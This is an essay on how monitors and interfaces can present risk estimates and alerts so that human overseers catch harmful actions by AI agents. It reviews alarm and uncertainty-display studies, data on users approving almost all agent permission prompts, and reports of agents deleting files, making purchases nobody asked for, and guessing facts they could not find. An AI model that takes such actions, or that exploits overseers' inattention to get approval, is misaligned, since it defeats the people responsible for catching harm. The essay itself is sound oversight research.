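Suppose an overseer receives two commands, each with an estimated 2.5% chance of harm. The company has inspected 10,000 commands like the first and found 250 harmful ones, and the monitor has already read everything the overseer could look up. The second command would delete a database table, but the monitor couldn't find out which database. Nine times out of ten, such commands target a test copy, where the risk is 0.1%. The rest target live customer data, where the risk is 24.1%, so the average is also 2.5%.

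An overseer who has to stop or pass immediately should treat the two commands alike. The expected loss from passing a command is 199 times its risk, so for the second command it is 0.9 × 199 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 199 × 24.1% = 4.975 units, the same as for the first. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the general point that a rational person needs only a correct probability to make such a choice, as long as they know nothing that the model doesn't.

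The two commands differ once the overseer has a third option. Suppose finding out the name of the database takes 0.2 units of time.

| Average cost, in units | First command (ample data) | Second command (database unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass now | 4.975 | 4.975 |
| Stop now | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Look further, then decide | 1.175 | 0.455 |

Looking further at the first command turns up nothing new and wastes 0.2 units. Looking further at the second usually reveals a test copy, so the overseer can let the command run.

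If p is the risk after the lookup and m is its average beforehand, the lookup is worth

V = min(1 − m, 199m) − average of min(1 − p, 199p).

V is zero if every plausible value of p is on the same side of the 0.5% threshold, because the overseer would then do the same thing whatever the lookup showed. A range from 1% to 6% is wide, but narrowing it would not change the decision. A risk that is equally likely to be 0.4% or 0.6% straddles the threshold, but a lookup is worth only 0.1 units because a mistake so close to the threshold does little harm. A second number beside the risk is useful when some plausible values are far enough across the threshold to justify a lookup.

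### Marking the estimates that could change a decision

A designer can use this rule to decide which cases to mark. *The HEART Interface* (Nourani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar display for a cardiothoracic intensive care unit. An AI system estimates each patient's risk of events such as stroke and kidney failure, and missing patient data can make the estimates very uncertain. The patient's page shows each risk as a coloured bar, with a dot for the estimate and a line through it for the range. If the range extends into another risk category, the bar gets a dashed border. The overview of the whole unit normally leaves out minimal risks, but it includes one if the uncertainty means it could be moderate.

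With the dashed border, a busy nurse doesn't have to compare every range with the category boundaries. Nourani and colleagues developed the display with clinicians over 16 months and evaluated it in an expert walkthrough, which can uncover problems with a design but doesn't measure whether patients get better care. The border is also only as useful as the boundaries, so on an overseer's display it should appear when the range crosses the action threshold.

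The mark should come with a reason, because different kinds of doubt call for different responses. Looking up the name of the database resolves the doubt about the second command. A third command is of a kind the agents have only recently started to use. The company has inspected 78 of these and found one harmful. If every risk from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the average of the plausible risks is now (1 + 1)/(78 + 2), or 2.5% again. A lookup won't narrow the range here, but inspecting more commands of the same kind will. The overseer can work out which of these to do from "database name missing" or "only 78 past cases", but not from "low confidence".

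Naming the missing information also helps an overseer who already knows it. If they know that this agent can access only the test copy, they can lower the estimate to 0.1% at once. If the display shows only 2.5%, they can't tell whether the monitor's estimate already includes this fact.

Some evidence favors hiding such gaps instead. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) studied explanations that show how much each input contributed to a model's output when some inputs were unreliable. Showing the resulting uncertainty improved people's understanding and trust but not their decisions, and it slowed them down. Giving the unreliable inputs less weight in the explanation did improve decisions. But if the display hides that the database name is missing, an overseer who could look it up loses the chance to.

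### How people misread intervals

The most common way to show a range is an interval, drawn as an error bar or a shaded band. For the third command, a 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 6.9%, leaving out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the plausible risks. For the first command, it runs from about 2.2% to 2.8%.

Readers may not realise that an interval shows uncertainty. Susan Joslyn and Sonia Savelli found that when a weather forecast used a graphic to show a range for the day's high temperature, a substantial minority of people took the ends of the range to be the daytime high and the night-time low, even though a key explained what they meant. Joslyn and Savelli call this a deterministic construal error, because the reader mistakes a statement about uncertainty for a statement of fact. An overseer could similarly think that "0.3% to 6.9%" means the risk changes during the day, or that it covers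 the command's mildest and worst possible effects.

Another mistake is to confuse uncertainty about an average with variation between individual cases. Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman tested this in 2020 with charts of a treatment's effect. Some charts had confidence intervals, which show how precisely researchers know the average and get narrower as they collect more data. Others had prediction intervals, which show how much individual results vary and stay wide even with more data. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated the treatment's effect, underestimated how much individual outcomes varied, and were willing to pay more for the treatment than people who saw prediction intervals.

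Overseers may make the same mistake with the first command's narrow interval, because "2.2% to 2.8%" looks precise. The interval estimates how often such commands cause harm, not whether this one will.

An interval also doesn't show how the plausible values are distributed within it. Only 6% of the plausible risks for the third command are below the 0.5% threshold, but because the interval crosses that threshold, an overseer may think the risk is about as likely to be below it as above it.

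### Density plots, dotplots and animations

A density plot shows the distribution as a curve. The area under the curve between two risks is the probability that the true risk lies between them, so the height of the curve at a single point isn't a probability. Because the total area is the same for every curve, a narrow curve must be tall. The first command's curve would be nearly nine times as tall as the third's, although their average risk is the same, so an overseer who reads height as danger would worry about the wrong command.

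A quantile dotplot replaces the area with dots that people can count. To draw one with 20 dots, the designer divides the distribution into 20 equally likely parts and puts a dot at the median of each, at the 2.5th, 7.5th and 12.5th percentiles and so on up to the 97.5th. For the third command, the first four dots are at 0.31%, 0.57%, 0.77% and 0.96%, and the last is at 6.85%. The designer then stacks nearby dots in columns, with a column edge at the action threshold so that no stack straddles it.

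| Plausible risk | Dots |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | ● |
| 0.5 to 1.5% | ●●●●●● |
| 1.5 to 2.5% | ●●●●● |
| 2.5 to 3.5% | ●●● |
| 3.5 to 4.5% | ●●● |
| 4.5 to 5.5% | ● |
| 5.5 to 6.5% | |
| 6.5 to 7.5% | ● |

Each dot stands for a 5% chance. One of the 20 is below the threshold, which is close to the exact figure of 6%.

Matthew Kay and colleagues introduced these dotplots in 2016 for predictions of when a bus would arrive. In their experiment, people's probability estimates varied less with dotplots than with density plots, by a factor of about 1.15. In 2018, Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested whether dotplots also improved decisions, using a task that paid participants for choosing well when to leave for a bus. With 50-dot plots, participants earned 97% of what the best possible choices would have earned on average, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted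 time. Their decisions were also more consistent.

Counting dots on a plot of plausible risks can badly mislead an overseer, although it works for a bus rider, who needs to know the chance that the bus will have come by a certain minute and can get it by counting the dots before that minute. The second command's plot would have 18 dots at 0.1% and two at 24.1%. An overseer who sees that 18 of the 20 dots are below the threshold will probably let the command run, at an average loss of 4.975 units, compared with 0.975 for stopping it. The two high dots matter more than the other 18 because the command is so much more dangerous if the database is live. If the overseer can't look anything up, the decision should depend on the average risk, so the plot has to show it prominently.

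Dotplots are better suited to quantities that vary, as arrival times do. In the running example, the 200 stopped actions include 15 harmful ones on average, but the number on a given day is usually between 9 and 21. A manager deciding how many investigators to have on duty could count dots on a plot of tomorrow's number of harmful actions, as the rider does with arrival times.

Hypothetical outcome plots are animations in which each frame shows one possible value, drawn at random from the distribution. Viewers see the uncertainty as movement and can count how often something happens. But an overseer who watched an eight-second loop for each of the day's 200 stopped actions would spend about 27 minutes on them.

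*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared these formats in an experiment with 622 people. Each managed a fantasy sports team and saw distributions of its possible scores with and without a new player. They estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million in game money for the player to improve their chance of a $3.17 million prize. Paying was worthwhile if the player would raise the score more than 74 times out of 100.

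| Format | Average error in the estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Quantile dotplot | 8.6 |
| Density plot | 12.4 |
| Animated outcomes | 14.0 |
| 95% interval | 14.8 |

People made the best estimates with dotplots, but not always the best decisions. Density plots led to the least biased decisions across the conditions. When the scores varied widely, people bought the player too readily with every format. Many people who estimated badly still decided well. Designers therefore can't assume that the chart people read most accurately will lead to the best decisions.

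The participants' own accounts help to explain the errors. Of the 442 who gave a usable description of their method, 62% judged how far apart the two distributions were and didn't mention how wide they were, although the displays showed both. Only 8% said they took the width into account. An easy and correct way to read the animations was to count the frames in which the team did better with the new player, but only 19 of 121 people did this.

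### Sets of possible answers

Some monitors choose among several answers, for example about what a command would do. Conformal prediction turns the model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard method. With 99 past commands whose effects are known, it works like this:

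1. For each past command, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high number means the model was far off.
2. Sort the 99 numbers and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.88.
3. For a new command, keep every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.88, or 12%.

If the model gives a command a 70% chance of deleting temporary files, 20% of deleting customer data, 7% of only reading data and 3% of sending data elsewhere, the set contains the first two answers. The guarantee depends on the new command coming from the same mix as the old ones. Its number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This argument fails if attackers change their methods.

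The 95% is how often the sets contain the right answer, averaged over all cases. It doesn't guarantee a 95% chance for the particular set on the screen, though Hullman and colleagues point out that even some researchers have described it that way. The rate may be much higher for some kinds of command than for others.

This makes the ordinary guarantee nearly useless for rare harms. If the only possible answers are "harmless" and "harmful", a display that always showed "harmless" would easily meet a 95% guarantee in the running example while missing all 20 harmful actions.

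A designer can ask for a separate guarantee for harmful actions, but this produces many more warnings. To include "harmful" in the set for at least 90% of harmful actions, the display would have to include it for all 1,000 actions with a risk of 0.4% or more. For 95%, it would have to include it for all 10,000 actions. The 95% guarantee also requires at least 19 known harmful examples. With fewer, the method has to include "harmful" in every set.

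A set doesn't show which of its answers is more likely, so the overseer then has to decide how to interpret "harmless or harmful". The strategies that Hullman and colleagues discuss include treating all the answers in the set as equally likely and preparing for the worst one. With the 90% guarantee, an overseer who follows either strategy will stop all 1,000 actions, including the 800 at 0.4% that should pass.

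Sets make more sense when there are many possible answers, but trials on such tasks have found different effects on how well people do. Cresswell and colleagues had 450 people identify objects, emotions in online comments, or types of name, with 10 or 20 possible answers. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw conformal sets that included the correct answer about as often as the top three did. People did better with the conformal sets than with the top three on all three tasks, scoring 59.1% against 55.4% on the emotions task. The sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and people did best when a set contained only one, so some of the advantage probably came from having fewer answers to consider. On two of the three tasks, the model's first choice alone was more accurate than people with either kind of help.

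*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared sets with stronger alternatives, the model's first answer or its top ten, both shown with probabilities. Its 600 participants chose among 1,000 labels for each image. When the images were distorted but still easy for the model, people scored 79.5% with sets and 89.6% with the first answer and its probability. When the distorted images were hard for the model, people did better with sets than with either alternative, because the top ten often left out the right label and the sets usually contained it. But on the images with the largest sets, which averaged 91 labels, people scored 51.1% with sets and 52.2% with no help.

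The two results are compatible. In the first trial nobody saw probabilities, so only the length of the set indicated how sure the model was. In the second, the competing displays showed this directly. A short set can help an overseer choose among several explanations of a command, and printing a calibrated probability beside each answer would restore most of the information the set omits.

### Does the spread help people who work with AI?

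As an earlier section described, experiments on showing people an AI's confidence have had mixed results. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people also benefit from seeing the spread of the estimate. In its first experiment, 445 people made predictions such as whether a student would pass a course. They were more accurate with an AI's predictions than without them, and slightly more accurate again when the display also showed how sure the AI was, though this second improvement was only just statistically significant. Their confidence in their own answers also matched their accuracy best when they saw how sure the AI was.

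The second experiment, with 600 people, compared a single probability with a whole distribution, and a needle on a dial with a dotplot. Neither choice significantly affected accuracy, speed, or how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy. Marusich and colleagues had expected the distribution to help, but participants had to choose one of two answers and couldn't gather more evidence. In that situation, the spread has no value even in theory, so the result doesn't show that it is useless to an overseer who can gather more evidence.

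The uncertainty information in these experiments was also better than a working system could provide. The researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and measured how much the AI's prediction varied. They used the true answers to check that this measure separated the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes. A company can run that check on past cases but not on the command its overseer is looking at now. The finding that format mattered little may not hold for poorer information or harder decisions, since the sports experiment found clear differences between formats.

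### When lower confidence is a good sign

Showing uncertainty can make people less sure of their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tool that forecasts a hospital ward's care needs and staff absences. The participants were 16 nurses and ward managers, most of whom draw up shift plans. On average, they rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.00 out of 7 with a plain forecast line and 3.94 with a shaded band for the 95% interval. Adding a record of how past forecasts had turned out brought the average to 4.44, which was not significantly different from either.

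Most participants couldn't read the band, so the fall probably didn't come from a better grasp of the forecast. When asked which days were the most or least uncertain, many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. On a scale where 1 means picking exactly the right days, participants averaged between 0.28 and 0.50 on these questions, compared with 0.94 or more when asked which days needed a change to the plan. They made these mistakes even though a note on the screen explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. Some participants who understood the band asked what they were supposed to do about it. One suggested planning spare staff for days when absences were uncertain.

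The band didn't significantly change how well participants answered the questions about the forecast itself, and their confidence was unrelated to how well they did, so the lower confidence looks like a drawback. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 16 participants and the researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks. But the participants were experienced planners and the designers had explained the band to them, so another short explanation is unlikely to prevent the drop in confidence.

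In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people identified plants and animals with an AI's help. Those who saw the AI's ranked labels with a probability for each were right 57% of the time, against 52% for those who saw only the ranked labels. Both groups were about equally confident on average, so the confidence of the group with probabilities was closer to its accuracy. People who knew more about the subject were less confident when they saw the probabilities, which the researchers consider appropriate. The group with probabilities still did slightly worse than the AI's first choice, which was right 59% of the time.

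An uncertainty display should lower an overseer's confidence only in cases where more evidence could change the decision. Average confidence is the wrong way to judge this. If a display makes the overseer less sure of every decision, their average confidence may match their accuracy, but they still won't know which decisions to check.

In the running example, suppose 30 of the 180 actions at 2.5% have a missing input like the unknown database, and the other 150 are like the first command. If the display marks the 30 and the overseer looks up only those, the company saves 15.6 units a day. If the display makes the overseer doubt all 180 and look up every one, the 150 unnecessary lookups cost 30 units, and the company loses 14.4 units a day compared with showing no uncertainty.

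## Alerting overseers to rare events

An overseer with other work to do can't watch a screen all day for 20 harmful actions among 10,000, so the system has to alert them. In the running example most alerts will be false, because a missed harm is so much worse than a needless stop. The designer therefore has to keep people responding to alerts even though most are false.

### Measuring an alarm

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on noisy evidence, sorts cases into four outcomes. A harmful action that sets off the alarm is a hit, and one that doesn't is a miss. A harmless action that sets it off is a false alarm, and one that doesn't is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that do.

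If an alarm sounds for every action above the 0.5% threshold, it is right 15 times a day and wrong 185 times, as in the earlier base-rate problem. Its hit rate is 75%, its false-alarm rate is 1.85%, and its positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) is 7.5%.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), combines the first two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Here z(75%) is 0.67 and z(1.85%) is −2.09, so d′, the difference between them, is 2.76. An alarm that sounded at the same rate for harmful and harmless actions would have a d′ of zero.

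| Alarm sounds at | Alarms a day | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% or more | 1,000 | 91% | 9.8% | 2.6 | 1.8% |
| 2.5% or more | 200 | 75% | 1.85% | 2.8 | 7.5% |
| 52.5% | 20 | 52.5% | 0.1% | 3.2 | 52.5% |

In this example, d′ changes with the cutoff. It would stay constant if the scores of harmful and harmless actions followed two normal curves of equal width, as the textbook model assumes. The strictest alarm has the highest d′ and the highest positive predictive value, but an overseer who relied on it would lose 1,900 units a day instead of 1,180. Neither measure accounts for the losses that errors cause, so the designer can't use either one to choose the cutoff.

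Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' theorem showed. If 30% of actions were harmful instead of 0.2%, 95% of alarms at the 0.5% threshold would be correct, with the same hit and false-alarm rates. Laboratory studies of alarms usually have much higher base rates than real oversight, so people who trust a system in the laboratory may stop trusting it at work.

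### Why people ignore alarms and miss rare targets

When most alarms are false, people respond slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) traces the effect to positive predictive values (the share of alarms that are true) below about 50%. In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, 43% of the alarms were true and people responded to about 70% of them. An overseer who responded to a random 70% of the 200 daily alarms in the running example would let through an average of 4.5 of the 15 harmful actions, raising the daily loss from 1,180 units to 2,020.

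People tend to miss rare events even when there are no false alarms. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 40% of breast cancers go unnoticed at the first screening. One reason is that radiologists so seldom see one. Jeremy Wolfe and Michael Van Wert explained this low-prevalence effect by two changes in how people search. When targets are rare, people give up sooner on each image and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Both habits reduce the total number of errors, but they are wrong for tasks where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

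An alarm weakens the low-prevalence effect for the cases it selects, because harmful actions are nearly 40 times as common among the 200 actions above the threshold as among all 10,000. The other 9,800 contain only five harmful actions, and an overseer who reads them all will probably miss most of the five.

### Do graded alarms help?

A graded alarm has more than two stages, each showing a different likelihood. Splitting the 200 alarms in the running example gives 20 red ones that are true 52.5% of the time and 180 amber ones that are true 2.5% of the time. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed such alarms in 1988. They hoped that knowing how likely an alarm was to be true would help people decide which ones deserved their attention.

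Wiczorek and colleagues tested the idea with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did arithmetic to order chemicals while an automatic system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. For each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. Each system gave 68 alerts. The "stages" include a green light for containers that seemed fine.

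| System | Alert | Number | Share that were true | Average number repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four. The whole improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between the systems.

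That result is poor for anyone worried mainly about misses, but the students were responding sensibly to their pay. They lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair, so their best policy was to ignore any alert that was true less than half the time. In the running example, the threshold is 0.5%, and an overseer who learns to ignore amber alarms will let 4.5 harmful actions through every day.

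In Wiczorek and Manzey's earlier experiment, people responded to 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow ones. At those rates, a graded alarm in the running example would lead to a loss of roughly 1,700 units a day. That is less than the 2,020 lost with a single alarm at a 70% response rate, but far more than the 1,180 lost by stopping everything above the threshold. If a designer uses two colours, amber needs an instruction, such as "keep blocked until checked", or people will take it to mean "probably fine".

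The extra stages may not be what helped. The students with four stages repaired most of the red and amber containers and almost none of the yellow ones, as if they were using a two-stage alarm with a stricter cutoff. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding such an alarm. Compared with the lenient two-stage alarm, only the four-stage alarm and the strict two-stage alarm improved people's sensitivity, and people missed the fewest faults with the strict one. The strict alarm itself missed more faults than the others, but people evidently ignored fewer of its alerts. If overseers ignore alarms, designers should therefore try a stricter cutoff before adding stages.

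Grading has a different advantage when people have their own evidence. In a laboratory experiment, people searched for reddish clusters of dots among bluish ones while a simulated computer aid marked clusters using information they could not see. They found targets more accurately when the colour of each mark showed how strong the aid's evidence was than when marks were only present or absent. The advantage was small, and weaker still against stricter yes-or-no marks. Most of the advantage remained when the aid graded only the clusters above its cutoff, which suggests that a display can leave low-risk cases unmarked and grade the rest.

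Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found a case where graded alerts did harm. Eighteen students searched X-ray images of bags for weapons with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In one condition the aid labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe", and in another it could also use "Warning" or "Possible safe". Students' performance did not differ significantly between the two formats at 70% or 80% reliability. At 90%, students with the graded alerts had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56, while those with only two labels did about 11% better than the aid.

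The graded messages contained more information, so a student who used them perfectly could not have done worse. A student could have matched the aid by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". To fall below it, the students must have overruled correct advice, and the hesitant wording may have encouraged them to. However, only about 16 of every 100 bags got a hesitant message at that reliability, and each reliability group had only six people, so the finding could easily be a fluke.

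If it is real, the experiments are still compatible. The chemical-plant students knew nothing about a container except its alert, so a more finely graded alert could only help them. The dot searchers had evidence about as good as the aid's, and the grades helped them decide how much weight to give the aid and how much to give their own evidence. The baggage screeners' aid, at 90% reliability, was probably better than they were, and signs of doubt in its alerts gave them a reason to trust themselves instead. Grades are therefore most useful where the overseer can respond differently to each one or can add good evidence. An overseer who can do neither is better off with a single alarm set at the right cutoff.

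### Wording the alert

Patterson and Kunar tested the content and timing of a computer aid's messages. In four experiments, 152 people looked for cancers in 300 breast X-rays, 30 of which showed a cancer. A message beside the image flagged 20 of the cancers and wrongly flagged 90 healthy images.

| Message on suspicious images | Message on the others |
|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | None |
| "Cancer Likely" | None |
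| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed the fewest cancers with the first design, and false alarms did not differ between designs. They missed more when every image had a message than when only the suspicious ones did. A display for overseers should therefore leave actions below the threshold unlabelled. Marking them "safe" would give overseers even less reason to look for the five harmful ones among them.

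The evidence for definite wording is weaker. When "Cancer Likely" was the only message used, people missed more cancers on images with the message than on images without it, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. "Cancer Present" was also false on 90 of the 110 images where it appeared, and a company that wrongly told its overseers "this command is harmful" 185 times a day would soon lose their trust. An alert can state the risk accurately and still give a definite instruction, such as "Keep this blocked until you have checked the folder name."

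Telling people how accurate a system is can make their decisions worse. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) reports a similar task with 645 people, in which 12 of 200 images contained a cancer. A red box correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and the researchers told half of those who used the boxes which figure applied. Those people raised more false alarms, had a lower d′ and missed just as many cancers as the others.

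Kunar and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy figure made people trust the system too much. But this explanation is doubtful, because the effect on false alarms appeared only with the two less accurate systems, which people had the least reason to trust. The figure was also the wrong one for judging whether a red box was correct. In the most accurate system, the boxes marked 83% of the cancers, but only 10 of the 58 boxes (17%) were on a cancer, because 47 healthy images also had one. An overseer who receives an alert needs to know how often such alerts are true, which is the positive predictive value. Wiczorek and colleagues gave their students that figure after a practice round, and the students responded to it well. The experiment with red boxes is a reason to test any statement about accuracy, but it doesn't show that designers should hide the positive predictive value.

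### How people approve the actions of AI agents

A permission prompt is an alert that requires an answer, but many coding agents show it so often that it no longer works as an alert. As the first section described, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command, especially late in a session. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being tested. Partway through the session, the dangerous command was shown in place of an ordinary prompt, and approving it ran nothing harmful.

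Anthropic also compared the testers with its classifier command by command, which makes it possible to work out how often both failed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human check to a classifier helps little if the person doing it has stopped reading. If a company had used both, the testers would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier.

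Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent and reports that customers get more work done when the agent interrupts them less. Its evidence from real use is also weaker than the evidence from the experiment. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

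In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each person used agents. Warning people about the danger is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them look closely. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

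Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions. A second group, which saw prompts only for ten actions picked out by a model, including all seven overreaching ones, blocked 54%.

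In the second group, seven in ten prompts concerned an action that went too far, compared with seven in 18 in the first group, but people in the second group were no stricter. One possible reason is that the prompts described each action in the same neutral words in both groups, so nothing on the screen explained why a prompt had appeared. A higher positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) may help only if people can see it or have time to learn it.

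A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, this group blocked 40% of such actions, the least of the three groups. Some people may have wanted what they approved, since a person can want a lounge pass they didn't ask for. Such approvals, along with the far higher share of unwanted actions, probably explain why Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers had such different refusal rates.

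People look more closely at some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many of those rejections probably happen because users want a different approach, not because of safety concerns, but they show that people are reading the plans. The agent presents a plan once per task, in ordinary language, when it is still easy to change.

### What people can't see in a prompt

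Even an attentive overseer can't judge a command if the approval prompt doesn't show what it will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Human approval was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to decide (some reports involved both). For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. People chose to publish these reports, so they are not a random sample and the counts don't measure how often such problems occur.

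Showing an agent's steps is not a good substitute for showing the effects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In the first, people asked the agent to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of the people noticed. The record of the agent's steps included the guess, but it was long and repetitive.

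In the second study, people judged an agent's finished answers using different summaries. They rejected 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart would show that the agent visited the right website, but not that it misread the page.

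The third study tested a new display built around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right. A faster, clearer display can therefore falsely reassure overseers, and their confidence doesn't show whether they have missed an error.

An alert should first state the command's effect in plain language, next to what the user asked for. Software can often find out the effect by running the command somewhere safe. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, lists which files each command changed and holds all of an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to allow a command after reading a report of its effects. The model is instructed not to treat a report without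 any sign of network traffic or stolen passwords as proof that the command is safe. An alert should give human overseers the same warning, because they can easily read "no harmful effects found" as "safe".

The alert also needs the reason for the interruption, the risk next to the threshold, and the result of doing nothing. The options should go beyond yes and no. Some systems let an administrator choose between allowing an action, warning about it, requiring an extra identity check and refusing it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). For an action with a 2.5% risk, an alert might read:

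> This command would delete 312 files from the shared folder "Invoices", which has no backup. You asked the agent to clear temporary files. About 25 of every 1,000 commands with a similar score destroy or leak data the user did not ask the agent to touch, and the limit is 5 per 1,000. The command stays blocked unless you allow it. You can also limit it to temporary files.

### When asking a person is worthwhile

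Software can block an action without interrupting anyone. In the running example, it could block all 200 actions above the threshold, and the loss would be 1,180 units, the same as for a perfect overseer who knew only the scores. A person can reduce this loss only by releasing harmless actions, and each harmful action they release by mistake adds 199 units to it.

Suppose a reviewer releases every harmless action and also a share m of the harmful ones. For an action with risk p, leaving it blocked costs (1−p) × C_stop on average, and sending it to the reviewer costs m × p × C_miss. Asking is cheaper if

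m < ((1−p) / p) × (C_stop / C_miss).

For the amber actions, with a risk of 2.5%, the limit on m is 39/199, or 19.6%, so the reviewer has to catch at least 80% of the harmful ones, and somewhat more once the designer counts review time. For the red actions, the limit is 0.45%, so the reviewer would have to catch more than 99.5%. Anthropic's testers caught 14% of dangerous commands. If reviewers did no better with the 200 blocked actions, they would release 13 harmful ones a day, and the loss would be about 3,570 units, three times what it would be if nobody reviewed them.

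Red actions should stay blocked, whereas in the usual design the most serious alarms are requests for permission. A red action is still a good reason to interrupt an overseer immediately, because an agent that tries something so likely to be harmful may be under an attacker's control and may try again. The overseer then needs to find out what the agent is doing, and the button that allows the command should not be the easiest one to press. Amber actions can wait for a batch review a few times a day, unless a delay would cause serious problems.

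Making actions reversible reduces the number of alerts further. If an undo function lowers the loss for each missed harm from 199 units to 9, the threshold rises to 10%, and only the 20 red actions need to stop. In tests of YoloFS, which works on this principle, agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's decision. But nobody can undo a leak, so YoloFS asks before an agent reads something sensitive, such as a private key. Among misuse reports with a known outcome, 40% involved irreparable damage.

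### Which cases to leave to automation

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that divides the work of checking an agent's actions between a classifier and a person. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since developers can reverse the edits. Most other actions go to the classifier, which has two stages. The first is quick and errs toward flagging actions, and the second reasons carefully about anything the first one flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

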